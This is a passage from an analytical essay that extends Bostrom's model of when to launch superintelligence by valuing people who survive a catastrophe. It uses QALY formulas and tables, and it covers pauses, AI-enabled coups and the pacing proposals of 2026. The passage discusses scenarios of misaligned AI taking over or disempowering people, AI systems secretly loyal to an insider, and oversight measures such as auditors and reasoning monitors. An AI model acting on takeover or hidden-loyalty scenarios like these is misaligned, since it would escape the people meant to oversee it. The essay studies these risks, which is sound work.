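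The British study that produced the older EQ-5D weights in the 1990s asked people to compare immediate death with a ten-year life that began in a bad health state and ended in full health. Some needed nine years and nine months of full health to make up for three months in the bad state, which implies a weight of −9.75/0.25, or −39. The researchers rescaled such answers so that none could fall below −1, and −39 became −0.975. This stopped a few extreme answers from dominating the average, which is sensible when a health service is comparing treatments.

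But it means that the usual floor of −1 doesn't show how bad life can get. A pace calculation that gives −1 to the worst life after a catastrophe assumes that a year of agony is only as bad as a year of ordinary life is good. Many people would want several good years, or several hundred, in exchange for one year of agony, and some would refuse any such trade. The questionnaire also describes illness, usually with somebody trying to help, and wasn't designed for deliberately inflicted suffering.

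### How long it could last

At present, death limits how much one person can suffer. Doctors can already delay death, and emergency workers interviewed for *Palliative care in the pre-hospital service in Brazil* said that putting a dying patient on a ventilator sometimes only prolongs the suffering of the patient and the family. The medicine that could give people 1,400 good years could prolong suffering for much longer, because it would work equally well on someone who is miserable.

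A person who spends 40 years at a weight of −1 accumulates −40 QALYs. Over 1,400 years she accumulates −1,400, which cancels out the gain of someone who lives equally long at a weight of 1 after a successful launch. Discounting the future at 3% a year shrinks these two totals to about −33 and 33, but many people would find it odd to care less about agony because it comes later.

Multiplying the weight by the number of years may also be too simple. In studies from the early 1980s, people said they could tolerate some severe conditions for a few months but would rather die than live with them for years. For them, each extra year is worse than the last. People who adapt would find each year easier, but adaptation is less plausible if a torturer can change his methods in response.

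Few regimes would last the full 1,400 years. If a cruel one has a 1% chance of falling each year, its victims suffer for a little under a century on average. That is still longer than almost anyone now lives, and a new regime might be no kinder.

The suffering would be much shorter if people could die when they chose. A person in a hopeless situation might wait a while in case things improved, but she would decide how long. Even now, most governments don't offer that choice to the terminally ill. *Palliative care‐based arguments against assisted dying* notes that only four of the 81 countries in a 2021 survey allowed assisted dying.

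Whether people could choose to die after a catastrophe would depend on why they were suffering. An AI that neglected people would have no reason to keep them alive, and a vain or selfish ruler would probably not care enough to stop them from dying. But a ruler bent on punishment would want his prisoners alive, as would a power holding people hostage. An AI with the nearly right goal of preventing death might make keeping people alive its top priority.

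## Adding survivors to the calculation

After a failed launch, a person might be dead, comfortable under a ruler she can't remove, or in lasting agony. Bostrom counts only death, which he values at zero. Replacing that zero with the catastrophe value, *W*, adds just one term to his model. Bostrom hasn't published this extension, so the formulas and results with *W* below are new.

*W* is an average that includes the dead, who count as 0. If half of humanity dies and the other half lives for 1,400 years at a quality weight of 0.5, each survivor gets 700 QALYs and *W* is 350.

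### The highest risk worth taking

Let *V₀* be the 40 years the average person can expect without superintelligence, *V₁* the 1,400 years she can expect after a successful launch, and *x* the probability of catastrophe. Launching today gives her (1 − *x*)*V₁* + *xW* expected QALYs, which is better than never launching if

*x* < (*V₁* − *V₀*)/(*V₁* − *W*).

| *W* | A catastrophe that would produce it | Highest risk worth taking |
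|---|---|---|
| Above 40 | Half of people die, and half live 1,400 years at a weight of 0.1 (*W* = 70) | No limit |
| 0 | Everyone dies | 97% |
| −140 | A tenth of people live 1,400 years at a weight of −1, and the rest die | 88% |
| −700 | Half of people live 1,400 years at −1, and the rest die | 65% |
| −1,400 | Everyone lives 1,400 years at −1 | 49% |

The last ceiling is close to one half because a year at −1 cancels a year at 1, so an even chance of either has an expected value of zero. It is slightly below half because people would also give up their present 40 years.

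The weight could also be worse than −1. If everyone lived for 1,400 years at −10, the ceiling would be about 9%. At −39, the most extreme answer in the British survey before rescaling, it would be 2.4%. A person-affecting view therefore doesn't always favour speed. In the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, one commenter defended such views but gave special weight to suffering, and thought the poor state of civilisation made launching AI less appealing.

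At the other end of the table, there is no limit on the acceptable probability of catastrophe once *W* exceeds 40, because even a certain catastrophe then gives the average person more QALYs than she has now. But in the first row's example, someone could reasonably refuse to trade 40 ordinary years for an even chance of death or 1,400 years of barely tolerable life, even though the gamble offers more expected QALYs.

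Whether *W* is positive or negative depends on how many survivors suffer and how badly. Suppose most survivors live under a strict ruler at a weight of 0.55, which gives each of them 770 QALYs over 1,400 years, and the others are in agony for just as long. If agony has a weight of −1, *W* is negative only if more than a third of the survivors are in agony. At a weight of −10 the threshold is about 5%, and at −39 it is about 1.4%.

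Those shares assume that every survivor gets the new medicine. A ruler might instead let ordinary people age and die while keeping his prisoners alive. An ordinary survivor would then have 40 years at 0.55, or 22 QALYs, and a prisoner at −1 would still have −1,400. *W* would be negative if as few as 1.6% of survivors were prisoners.

### How the launch date moves

In the timing model, a launch after *t* years carries a catastrophe probability of *p* = *p₀*e^(−*rt*). With *W* included, the average person can expect

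*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m₀t*))/*m₀* + e^(−*m₀t*) × [(1 − *p*)*V₁* + *pW*] QALYs.

At the best date, another year of waiting gains as much as it loses:

1 + *rp*(*V₁* − *W*) = *m₀*[*V₁* − *p*(*V₁* − *W*)].

The left side contains the year she lives while waiting and the value of the risk that safety work removes. The right side is her chance of dying that year, multiplied by what she would miss. A worse catastrophe favours waiting in two ways. It raises the left side, because each point of risk removed is worth more, and it lowers the right side, because someone who dies before a dangerous launch misses less.

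Solving for *p* gives the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

*p\** = (*m₀* − *m₁*)/(*m₀* + *r*) × *V₁*/(*V₁* − *W*).

The first fraction is Bostrom's own threshold, which is 18.6% when safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The second is the only change. As long as some waiting is best both with and without *W*, the optimal delay changes by

(1/*r*) × ln(1 − *W*/*V₁*) years.

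At 10% yearly safety progress, a *W* of −140 adds 11 months to the best wait, −700 adds 3.8 years, and −1,400 adds 6.6 years. A *W* of 700 shortens the wait by 6.6 years, or to zero if it was already shorter than that. In the case with a 20% risk today, Bostrom's model gives a wait of eight months, which a *W* of −1,400 lengthens to 7.3 years.

The speed of safety work matters a great deal here. A *W* of −1,400 halves the acceptable risk, so it lengthens the wait by however long safety work takes to halve the actual risk. That is one year if progress is 50% a year and 69 years if it is 1%. With a 50% risk today and 1% progress, Bostrom's undiscounted model favours launching at once, whereas a *W* of −1,400 makes it best to wait 36.5 years. (The change is less than 69 years because the starting risk was already well below the original threshold.)

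The formula for the change doesn't include *m₀*, the death rate before the launch. A rate below Bostrom's 2.5% a year would make every wait longer, but it wouldn't affect how many years a given *W* adds, as long as some waiting was already best.

### Two ways of counting only extinction

Suppose a launch today has a 10% chance of killing everyone, a 30% chance of leaving everyone alive but disempowered, and a 60% chance of success. Disempowered people would live 1,400 years at a quality weight of 0.2. Both risks shrink by 10% for each year of delay, though they might actually shrink at different rates.

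Someone who worries only about extinction might count outcomes with disempowered survivors as successes. That puts the risk at 10%, below the 18.6% threshold, so she launches now. Or she might treat every catastrophe as if it killed everyone, as Bostrom's model does. The risk is then 40%, and the best choice is to wait 7.3 years.

Valuing each outcome separately gives a date in between. The simplest method is to multiply the probability of each outcome by the share of a successful launch's value that people would lose, then add the results. In extinction they lose all of it, which adds 10 percentage points. In disempowerment, at a weight of 0.2, they lose 80%, which adds 24. The total is equivalent to a 34% risk of death, and the best wait is 5.7 years. If the survivors' weight is −1, they lose twice the value of a successful launch, because they miss a good life and live an equally bad one.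 The total is 70%, and the best wait is 12.6 years.

The table adds the single guesses for life under a lenient ruler (0.9) and a strict one (0.55).

| Quality weight of the disempowered survivors | Best wait | Expected QALYs if launched now | Expected QALYs at the best date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (counted as success) | None | 1,260 | 1,260 |
| 0.9 (lenient ruler) | None | 1,218 | 1,218 |
| 0.55 (strict ruler) | 2.2 years | 1,071 | 1,080 |
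| 0.2 | 5.7 years | 924 | 993 |
| 0 (counted as dead) | 7.3 years | 840 | 957 |
| −1 | 12.6 years | 420 | 843 |

Counting only extinction can therefore give a launch date that is too early or too late. Treating survivors as successes makes the date too early whenever their lives are much worse than life after a good launch. In this example, it gives the right date only if their weight is about 0.71 or higher. Treating survivors as dead makes the date too late if their lives are worth living on average, and too early if their lives are worse than death.

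People can make either mistake without noticing, because the mistake comes from which probability they put into the formula. If they use a forecast of extinction alone, they count takeovers with survivors as successes. If they use an answer to the AI Impacts question, which combines extinction with disempowerment, they count those survivors as dead.

Survivors' lifespan can matter as much as their quality of life. If disempowered people kept their present quality of life but got no life-extending medicine, each would have 40 QALYs, and the best wait would be 7.0 years. That is almost the same wait as if they had died, because 40 years is so little compared with 1,400. For the same reason, 40 years at a quality of −1 gives a wait of 7.5 years, which is also close to the result for death. Many people would reject a method that treats an ordinary lifetime and a lifetime of misery as nearly equal.

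A mistake about the survivors' weight also does more harm if it leads people to launch too early than if it leads them to wait too long. If the weight turned out to be −1, launching now would give people 420 expected QALYs, half of what they would get by waiting 12.6 years. If it turned out to be 0.9, waiting 7.3 years unnecessarily would give them 1,104 instead of 1,218, a loss of about 9%. But comfortable powerlessness seems much more likely than a world in which everyone suffers, so the larger loss doesn't by itself show that waiting is better.

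### Suffering that lasts for centuries

Discounting shrinks distant suffering and distant happiness alike, so its effect depends on when each occurs. At 3% a year, 1,400 years at a weight of 1 shrink to about 33 QALYs and the same period at −1 shrinks to about −33, so the ratio between them doesn't change. A catastrophe that leaves everyone at −1 for 1,400 years still adds 6.6 years to the wait and halves the ceiling for launching now, from 44% to 22%.

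Discounting makes a shorter period of suffering matter much more. Forty years at −1 add only about three months to the wait if people value all years equally, but 4.2 years at a 3% discount rate. The suffering starts right after the launch, so it keeps most of its weight, while most of the happy centuries that would otherwise far outweigh it are too far away to count for much.

Discounting can change whether a life seems worth living. Suppose a cruel regime has a 1% chance of falling each year, and its victims then live freely, at a weight of 1, for the rest of their lives. On average, a victim spends about 93 years under the regime, at a weight of −1, and then 1,307 years free. Without discounting, her total is 1,213 QALYs, so her fate counts as nearly a success in the model. At a 3% discount rate, her total is about −17, which is worse than dying at the launch. People in pain often want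 to live if they expect to recover, but few would consider a century of torment minor because a good life followed it.

Discounting makes late suffering look trivial. By this accounting, a ruler who turned cruel after a hundred years of leniency would do only about a twentieth as much harm as one who was cruel from the start.

A person could also discount her pleasures but not her agony. The prize would then be worth 33 QALYs, while 1,400 years at −1 would still count as −1,400 QALYs. The ceiling for launching now would fall to about 1%, and including the catastrophe in the calculation would add 36 years to the wait.

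### Risk aversion when the total is negative

Bostrom mainly represents risk aversion by raising a person's discounted QALYs to the power 0.74. This works only if the total isn't negative, because a negative number raised to the power 0.74 isn't a real number. If people launch today and *W* is even slightly below zero, the function is undefined. Adding a large constant to every total would keep it positive, but the best date would then depend on the size of the constant.

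The function also behaves strangely at zero QALYs, where its curve is infinitely steep. Someone who dies in a launch today has no further QALYs, so the first few moments of waiting seem enormously valuable. This is why Bostrom's results include a wait of 3.1 days when the risk is 20% and safety improves by only 0.1% a year.

He also tests an exponential function,

*u*(*x*) = (1 − e^(−*κx*))/*κ*, with *κ* ≈ 0.004,

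where *x* is again a person's total of discounted QALYs. He treats it as a check, because power functions usually fit people's choices about length of life better. But it does have a value for negative totals, and it gives a loss more weight than a gain of the same size.

With 3% discounting and life after a successful launch twice as good as now, a successful launch is worth about 65 QALYs. If a catastrophe gives everyone −33 QALYs, someone who isn't averse to risk does better launching today than never launching, up to a 48% risk of catastrophe. Risk aversion makes only a modest difference here, lowering that limit to 43% with the exponential function.

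The same function gives implausibly strong aversion to larger losses. Without discounting, and with 1,400 years at either 1 or −1, the ceiling falls from 49% to 0.3%. Bostrom chose *κ* to match the studies at a prize of 65 QALYs, but this function makes people's aversion grow in proportion to the amount at stake, so at 1,400 it is more than twenty times stronger. Some people would refuse any noticeable risk of centuries of agony, but the 0.3% comes from applying the function far beyond the range he fitted it to.

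### Who should want to wait longer

Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than healthy, comfortable people should, because they have less to lose and some of them would die before a later one. The table applies the extended formula to people with different life expectancies, using the same 10% chance of extinction and 30% chance of disempowerment.

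| Years left without superintelligence | Best wait if survivors' weight is 0.2 | Best wait if it is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (someone terminally ill) | None | None |
| 8 (someone in her early eighties) | None | 2.5 years |
| 40 (the average person) | 5.7 years | 12.6 years |
| 60 (someone around 20) | 9.1 years | 15.9 years |

The last row probably understates how long young people should wait, because the model's constant death rate is far too high for them over the next decade.

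Even dying people have something to lose if a launch could leave them worse off than dead, because without it they would die before that suffering could begin. If the only danger is extinction, a woman with a year to live should accept a risk of almost 100% for a chance at 1,400 years. If the danger is 1,400 years at a quality of life of −1, she should accept a risk of at most 50%.

Poverty matters mainly when future years are discounted. Without discounting, someone whose present life has a quality weight of 0.5 gives up 20 QALYs instead of 40, and either is trivial beside the 1,400 she could expect if the launch succeeds. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the highest risk of catastrophe at which launching now is in her interest is 72%, compared with 44% for someone at a weight of 1. If a catastrophe means 1,400 years at a weight of −1, these limits fall to 36% and 22%.

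The biggest differences may be political. Suppose that after a takeover 99% of people live under a lenient ruler at 0.9, while the other 1% belong to a group the ruler hates and live at −1. The persecuted group is so small that the average weight is still 0.88, which makes today the best date for the average person in the same example. But someone who knows she is in the persecuted group should want to wait 12.6 years.

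Few people can be sure in advance whether they would be on the winning side. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes the total and permanent victory of one's ideological enemies as a bad ending people can imagine. Supporters of two rival parties can both imagine it, but it can't happen to both. Journalists, dissidents and members of minorities that several powerful groups dislike have better grounds to expect to do worse than average, whoever wins.

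Some people might expect to do better than average. If a company head or president used obedient AI to seize power, the coup would be part of the catastrophe for everyone else but a success for him. *W* therefore shouldn't make him any more cautious about a coup he expects to win. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity. A would-be ruler has even more reason to gamble, because other people would suffer most of the harm if he succeeded.

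Bostrom also considers prioritarianism, the view that the worst off should get extra weight. He argues that it favours an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor are worse off and have the most to gain. That follows if "worst off" means the people with the worst prospects today. But a prioritarian could instead give extra weight to whoever ends up with the worst life. If a launch could lead to people being tormented for centuries, those people would be worse off than anyone who dies of old age, so preventing their suffering would be a reason to wait.

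### How other models value a takeover

Economists who model AI risk have mostly made the same simplification as Bostrom. In Charles Jones's 2024 model, as Bostrom describes it, society decides how long to use AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, come closer to including survivors. They ask how much risk a benevolent planner should accept for faster growth, and they define doom as "human extinction or permanent disempowerment". But their calculation gives every takeover by misaligned AI a value of zero. They also assume that people always consume more than they need to survive, so that life never has a negative value. They call this assumption essential because death counts as zero in their model. They list suffering in a "dystopian world" under AI rule among the possible side effects of growth,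 but it affects their results only by raising the chance of extinction.

Their answers depend mostly on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. With a 3% discount rate and growth of 30% a year after a successful takeover by well-aligned AI, the planner accepts a 45% risk of immediate doom if people gain the same amount from each doubling of consumption. If the benefit shrinks faster, at a rate closer to most empirical estimates, the highest acceptable risk is only 0.28%. (The text gives 0.0028%, but the table gives 0.0028 as a fraction, which is 0.28%.) This is far below Bostrom's 97% partly because they consider a gain in consumption growth, whereas he considers a gain of 1,360 years of life.

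*W* changes their ceilings by the same factor as it changes Bostrom's. If disempowerment were as bad as a successful launch is good, the ceilings would roughly halve, from 45% to 23% and from 0.28% to 0.14%. If it were half as good as a successful launch, they would roughly double, to 91% and 0.56%.

The right *W* is harder to find for their model, because only consumption makes people in it better off. In the case with the 0.28% ceiling, a person whose living standard kept growing at the model's no-takeover rate would have 99.7% of the value of the best outcome. A rich pensioner with no control over her life would therefore count as almost a complete success if she were valued by her consumption, but she counts as dead because the model sets the value of doom to zero. Valuing her life correctly would require a separate term for control.

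Growiec and Prettner do give some value to outcomes in which people live well for a while before AI kills them. If AI is safe at first but kills everyone after 50 years, their planner accepts a risk of about 1.2% instead of 0.28%. Since 50 good years before extinction change the acceptable risk this much, 50 bad years could also change it substantially.

### What people would agree to

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, attacks Bostrom's paper for leaving out consent and future generations, and for considering people's well-being but hardly any of their other preferences. He is also appalled that an immediate launch is sometimes best in Bostrom's models even at a 95% risk of doom. He doesn't discuss people who survive a takeover.

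Counting survivors could strengthen or weaken that last objection. If a catastrophe killed nobody and left everyone with 1,400 years at −1, a risk above 50% would never be acceptable in the undiscounted model, regardless of the death rate before launch or the speed of safety progress. If survivors did well enough to bring *W* above 40, launching would be better than never launching even at a 100% risk of catastrophe.

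Häggström also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He guesses that if you asked the average person what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 she would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, she wouldn't say 95%, 20% or even 1%. She would find the question absurd. No survey backs up his guess, but someone who would accept at most a 1% risk must value the years she already expects 99% as highly as the much longer life.

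If such a person survived a takeover with an ordinary lifespan and control over her own life, she would lose only 1% of what a successful launch offered her. Bostrom's undiscounted model would put her loss at 97%. She would still lose everything in an extinction, and lasting misery would be worse for her than that. If the misery was as bad as the long life was good, she would accept at most a 0.5% risk of it.

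A lower quality weight can also reflect a person's wish to control her own life, which addresses part of Häggström's complaint about preferences but not his complaint about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. A person who voted against the launch and then lived under a ruler she couldn't remove would have a grievance even if her life went well, and she would no longer be able to withdraw her consent.

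## Whether waiting reduces these harms

A harm is a reason to wait only if waiting makes it less likely or puts it off. In the example with a 10% chance of extinction and a 30% chance of disempowerment, the best wait was 5.7 years, assuming both risks shrank by 10% for each year of delay. In reality, they could shrink at very different speeds. Researchers might learn how to stop an AI from killing everyone without learning anything that would stop a president from using an obedient AI to stay in office for life.

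### Giving each risk its own rate

Bostrom's models have one risk that shrinks at one rate, so the formula and results below, which use two, are new. Let *x* be the probability of extinction at launch, shrinking at rate *r*, and *y* the probability of disempowerment, shrinking at rate *s*. The survivors' quality weight is again 0.2, so disempowerment costs them 80% of the value of a successful launch. Further delay is worthwhile as long as

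*x*(*m₀* + *r*) + 0.8*y*(*m₀* + *s*) > *m₀* − *m₁*.

A launch today is worth 924 expected QALYs to the average person. If she waits, she has a 2.5% chance per year of dying first, which costs her about 23 QALYs a year, and she gains one QALY a year from ordinary life in the meantime. When both risks shrink by 10% a year, the safer launch adds about 50 QALYs a year, so delay gains her about 28. When only extinction shrinks, the safer launch adds about 15, and delay loses her about 7. (These are the rates at the moment the delay starts. Over the whole first year, the gain is about 25 and the loss about 8.)

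The risk of extinction falls by 10% a year in every row of the table.

| What waiting does to the 30% risk of disempowerment | QALYs gained or lost per year of delay, at the start | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts it by 10% a year | +28 | 5.7 years |
| Cuts half of it by 10% a year and leaves the other half alone | +10 | 2.8 years |
| Leaves it alone | −7 | None |
| Raises it by as much as extinction falls | −19 | None |
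| Raises it by 5% a year | −24 | None |

Some delay is worthwhile even if the risk of disempowerment falls only slightly each year, as long as it falls by more than about 2.2% a year.

Delaying disempowerment without making it less likely gives people one more ordinary year for each year of delay, which is very little in a model where lives last for centuries. The delay matters more if life under the new regime would be worse than death. If that life has a weight of −1, launching today is worth only 420 QALYs, so anyone who dies before the launch misses much less. The best wait is then 3.2 years, even if waiting makes only extinction less likely.

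Nobody has measured these rates. The 10% is one of several values Bostrom tried, and he didn't try it for disempowerment.

### Safer AI and more obedient AI

Alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend, could reduce the risks of both death and disempowerment, because a misaligned AI that never seizes power would neither kill people nor rule them. If most disempowerment would come from misaligned AI, something like the first row of the table is plausible.

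Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks extra time would now help a great deal. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a serious way. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that current models, by contrast, are a "gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. This is a good reason to think a year of research is worth more now than it was in 2023, but we can't infer from it how much risk a year removes.

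Partial success could move people from one bad outcome to another. Suppose researchers teach an AI to care about people enough to keep them alive, but not enough to let them run their own lives. Each percentage point of probability that shifts from extinction to disempowerment gains the average person 2.8 QALYs, compared with 14 for a point that shifts from extinction to success. If delay only turns deaths into this kind of survival, she loses about 19 QALYs for each year of waiting. If the survivors' lives are worse than death, the research makes her prospects worse.

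Making AI fully obedient to its owner could also make it easier for people to seize power. One commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that plotters would have to trust their AI not to keep the power for itself. An unreliable AI is therefore some deterrent to a coup, and good alignment research removes that deterrent. The outcome depends on what researchers teach the AI to obey. An AI that follows every instruction from the head of the company would be far more useful for a coup than one that follows the law even when its owner objects.

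The research that AI companies have described mostly addresses misbehavior by AI rather than by its owners. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, lists more secure research environments, closer monitoring of the reasoning that models write down, and alignment research. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would use the time for better engineering practice, alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Some of this could help against coups, since a researcher who can see what a model is trying to do might discover that it is secretly loyal to someone. But it seems more likely to reduce the danger from misaligned AI than from people, so the table's second row is probably closer to the truth than the first.

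### Whether institutions would catch up

More time could also help courts, parliaments and regulators prepare. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes these institutions as very slow. If so, a short delay may end before they have done anything. The EU's AI Act took about 3.3 years to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. A similar process would outlast the 2.8-year wait in the table.

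A delay might help more if legislators had already agreed what to do and only needed time to carry it out. They could also act on the gradual scenario before governments stop depending on people. For example, a law guaranteeing a human hearing to anyone who loses a benefit is easier to win while the government still needs people's votes.

Delaying superintelligence doesn't stop companies and governments from replacing people with the AI they already have. During a five-year pause in training new models, an employer could still automate its call centre and a welfare agency could still hand its decisions to software. People might lose bargaining power during the wait, and so have less say over superintelligence than if it had come sooner. A pause would slow this loss, since weaker AI can replace fewer people. Whether the total risk at launch rises or falls depends on whether laws change faster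 than jobs disappear, and I know of no evidence that settles this.

### How a pause could concentrate power

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Some would waste the effort. For example, if a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Others could raise the risk of extinction. If chips and algorithms kept improving while nobody was allowed to train new models, AI might advance explosively once the pause ended.

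The most worrying disempowerment risks from a pause concern who controls AI while it lasts. A government might stop civilian work but exempt its armed forces. Development would then continue with less transparency and democratic oversight, and perhaps less competent alignment work. Bostrom thinks this could make an AI-assisted coup more likely. Enforcing a pause could also require a powerful control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. And a pause that caused a recession could leave people fighting over a shrinking economy. Bostrom mentions only conflict and tribalism here, but people in that situation might also be more willing to support a strongman.

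These dangers could cancel the benefit of waiting. Suppose each year of a pause carries some chance of producing a tyranny in which everyone lives for 1,400 years at a weight of 0.2. Under it, each person would lose 644 of her 924 expected QALYs. A chance of about 4.4% a year would cancel the gain of 28 QALYs, even if the pause cut the risks of both extinction and disempowerment at launch by 10% a year. With the smaller gain of 10 QALYs, a chance of 1.6% would be enough.

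Bostrom thinks the danger depends on how the pause comes about. He is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up, although he notes that the lead is currently a few months at most. A moratorium imposed by one government carries more risk of militarisation and of a "self-coup", in which someone in office seizes more power. An international ban on all new frontier systems, with effective verification, might avoid both, since no army would be exempt. But it could become permanent, and the body enforcing it could become oppressive.

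The risk of a coup makes the leading developer's pause look less attractive. During the pause Bostrom favours, between building the system and deploying it widely, only a few executives or officials would have access to the most capable AI in the world. Such exclusive access is one of the three routes to a coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. The danger to everybody's freedom could therefore be greatest during the months that are most useful for alignment.

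### Designs that might avoid this

The obvious reply to Bostrom is that racing concentrates power too. Even without a pause, governments compete for military advantage and can restrict AI. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier systems and releasing them selectively, with few rules and little transparency. The right comparison is between the chance of a coup during a pause and the chance if the race continues, but Bostrom doesn't make it in his list.

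A control apparatus also needn't watch ordinary people, because training the most advanced models takes enormous data centres, and inspectors could check those instead. This works best for a short pause. Bostrom points out that a long pause might last until dangerous models could run on home computers, and enforcing it would then mean inspecting everyone's computer. If American and Chinese projects are level, he suggests a more limited arrangement in which both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors confirming that their biggest AI centres were idle. A fixed end date makes a permanent ban less likely. The inspectors would need access to military sites, since the armed forces have large computers too.

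Governments may find it easier to agree on reducing the risk from misaligned AI than on limiting their own power, because an AI takeover would be a disaster for all of them. But a government that expects to win the race may regard control over everyone else as the prize. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes Donald Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins", and describes a model of a two-player race in which a larger advantage for the winner leaves less room for agreement.

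Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards aimed directly at preventing coups. Developers would train AI to refuse to help with them, auditors would look for secret loyalties, and several independent institutions would have access to the most capable systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposal to spread data centres across democratic countries has a similar purpose.

Some of these measures need hardly any time. Within a week, a company could add a rule against helping with coups to the document that describes how its AI should behave. Others are slower. Finding a loyalty that a skilled insider has hidden in an AI is an unsolved research problem, and building data centres takes years. All of these measures have to be in place before anyone has AI that can replace an army, because someone who already has it could ignore the auditors. Delay could reduce the risk of a coup considerably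 if it comes before that point, but might increase the risk if it comes afterwards, when one group holds the system.

### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked governments to control the speed of AI development. By 28 July it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Fortune reported that the letter asks for tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time, and for international coordination in building them. Such tools wouldn't reduce any risk by themselves, but they would address some of Bostrom's worries about cheating and about work moving to less careful developers.

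The letter's main concern is that AI will soon do AI research by itself. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, examined its claims. They write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that there is empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but that it is less clear how much this would speed up gains in AI's capabilities. If the acceleration is modest, institutions would have more time to adapt even without a slowdown.

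Amodei followed in September with a three-step plan. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic countries would coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He lists the risks at the start of the essay as loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption.

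He gives no number for "greatly", but suppose two extra years halved the 10% risk of extinction. If they also halved the 30% risk of disempowerment, the average person would gain about 183 QALYs compared with launching now. If the risk of disempowerment stayed at 30%, she would gain only about 23. If everyone saved from extinction ended up disempowered, she would lose about 30. In all three cases, roughly 124 million people would die during those two years at the current death rate.

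"AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," Amodei wrote in a January essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and he ranked AI companies themselves as the next tier of risk. His September plan partly addresses the risk from companies. Evaluators who examine how a model is trained might notice an executive building in a secret loyalty, if they knew to look for one and had somewhere to report it.

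The plan's effect on people outside the leading democracies is less clear. Amodei wants to slow down without letting China catch up, so he combines pacing with restrictions on the chips China can buy. That might spare Chinese citizens, and perhaps others, from a dictatorship with the world's best AI, but it would also leave them dependent on American companies and officials they can't vote out. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's state-run *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

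The New Indian Express questions whether anyone could verify such a limit between rivals. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, which other countries could detect, but not underground tests, which they couldn't. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the building could tell the difference, which is a strong argument for starting with them, but a country running a secret military programme is unlikely to let them in.

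On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says it calls for steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord is mainly about oversight, so any protection it gives comes from better checks, not later launches. An auditor might catch an executive misusing a company's AI. The accord offers much less protection against a president who does the same, because he could abandon a voluntary agreement at any time.

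Amodei's November essay calls for legislation and again rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Regulators could also block a model's internal use if the risk was unacceptable. That power matters for coups because a group planning one wouldn't need to release its AI to the public. The waiting period alone wouldn't stop such a group, since it restricts using a model to build new models, not using it for planning, hacking or persuasion.

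Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days and that Amodei said the period could grow. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. If that delayed the launch of superintelligence by six weeks, the average person in the worked example would gain about 3 QALYs if both risks were falling and lose about 1 if only extinction risk was. One company's postponement may not delay the launch at all, because its competitors can keep going.

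In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports the evaluators but writes that the companies haven't given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that required risk reports and audits would have "teeth", since a company could write one report for the regulator and another for itself. Both problems are worse for coups than for accidents, because an executive planning to seize power has every reason to hide the plan, while a company has its own reasons to find out whether its AI is misaligned.

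OpenAI's proposal, published on 30 November, goes further than the others on human control. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, want limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human intelligence, with the limits changing as confidence in safety grows. They argue that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was far beyond their understanding, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. In September, Altman had warned about humans losing control to AI and about power concentrating in a single person or company. A limit on intelligence mainly addresses the loss of control to AI, since a modestly superhuman AI that obeyed one person might be enough for a coup.

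Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) quotes Altman and Brockman as saying they would rather never create superintelligence than create it in a way that makes humanity lose control over its future. People alive today would give up very little under that commitment if AI short of superintelligence could still cure ageing, but otherwise they would each have only about 40 more years to live.
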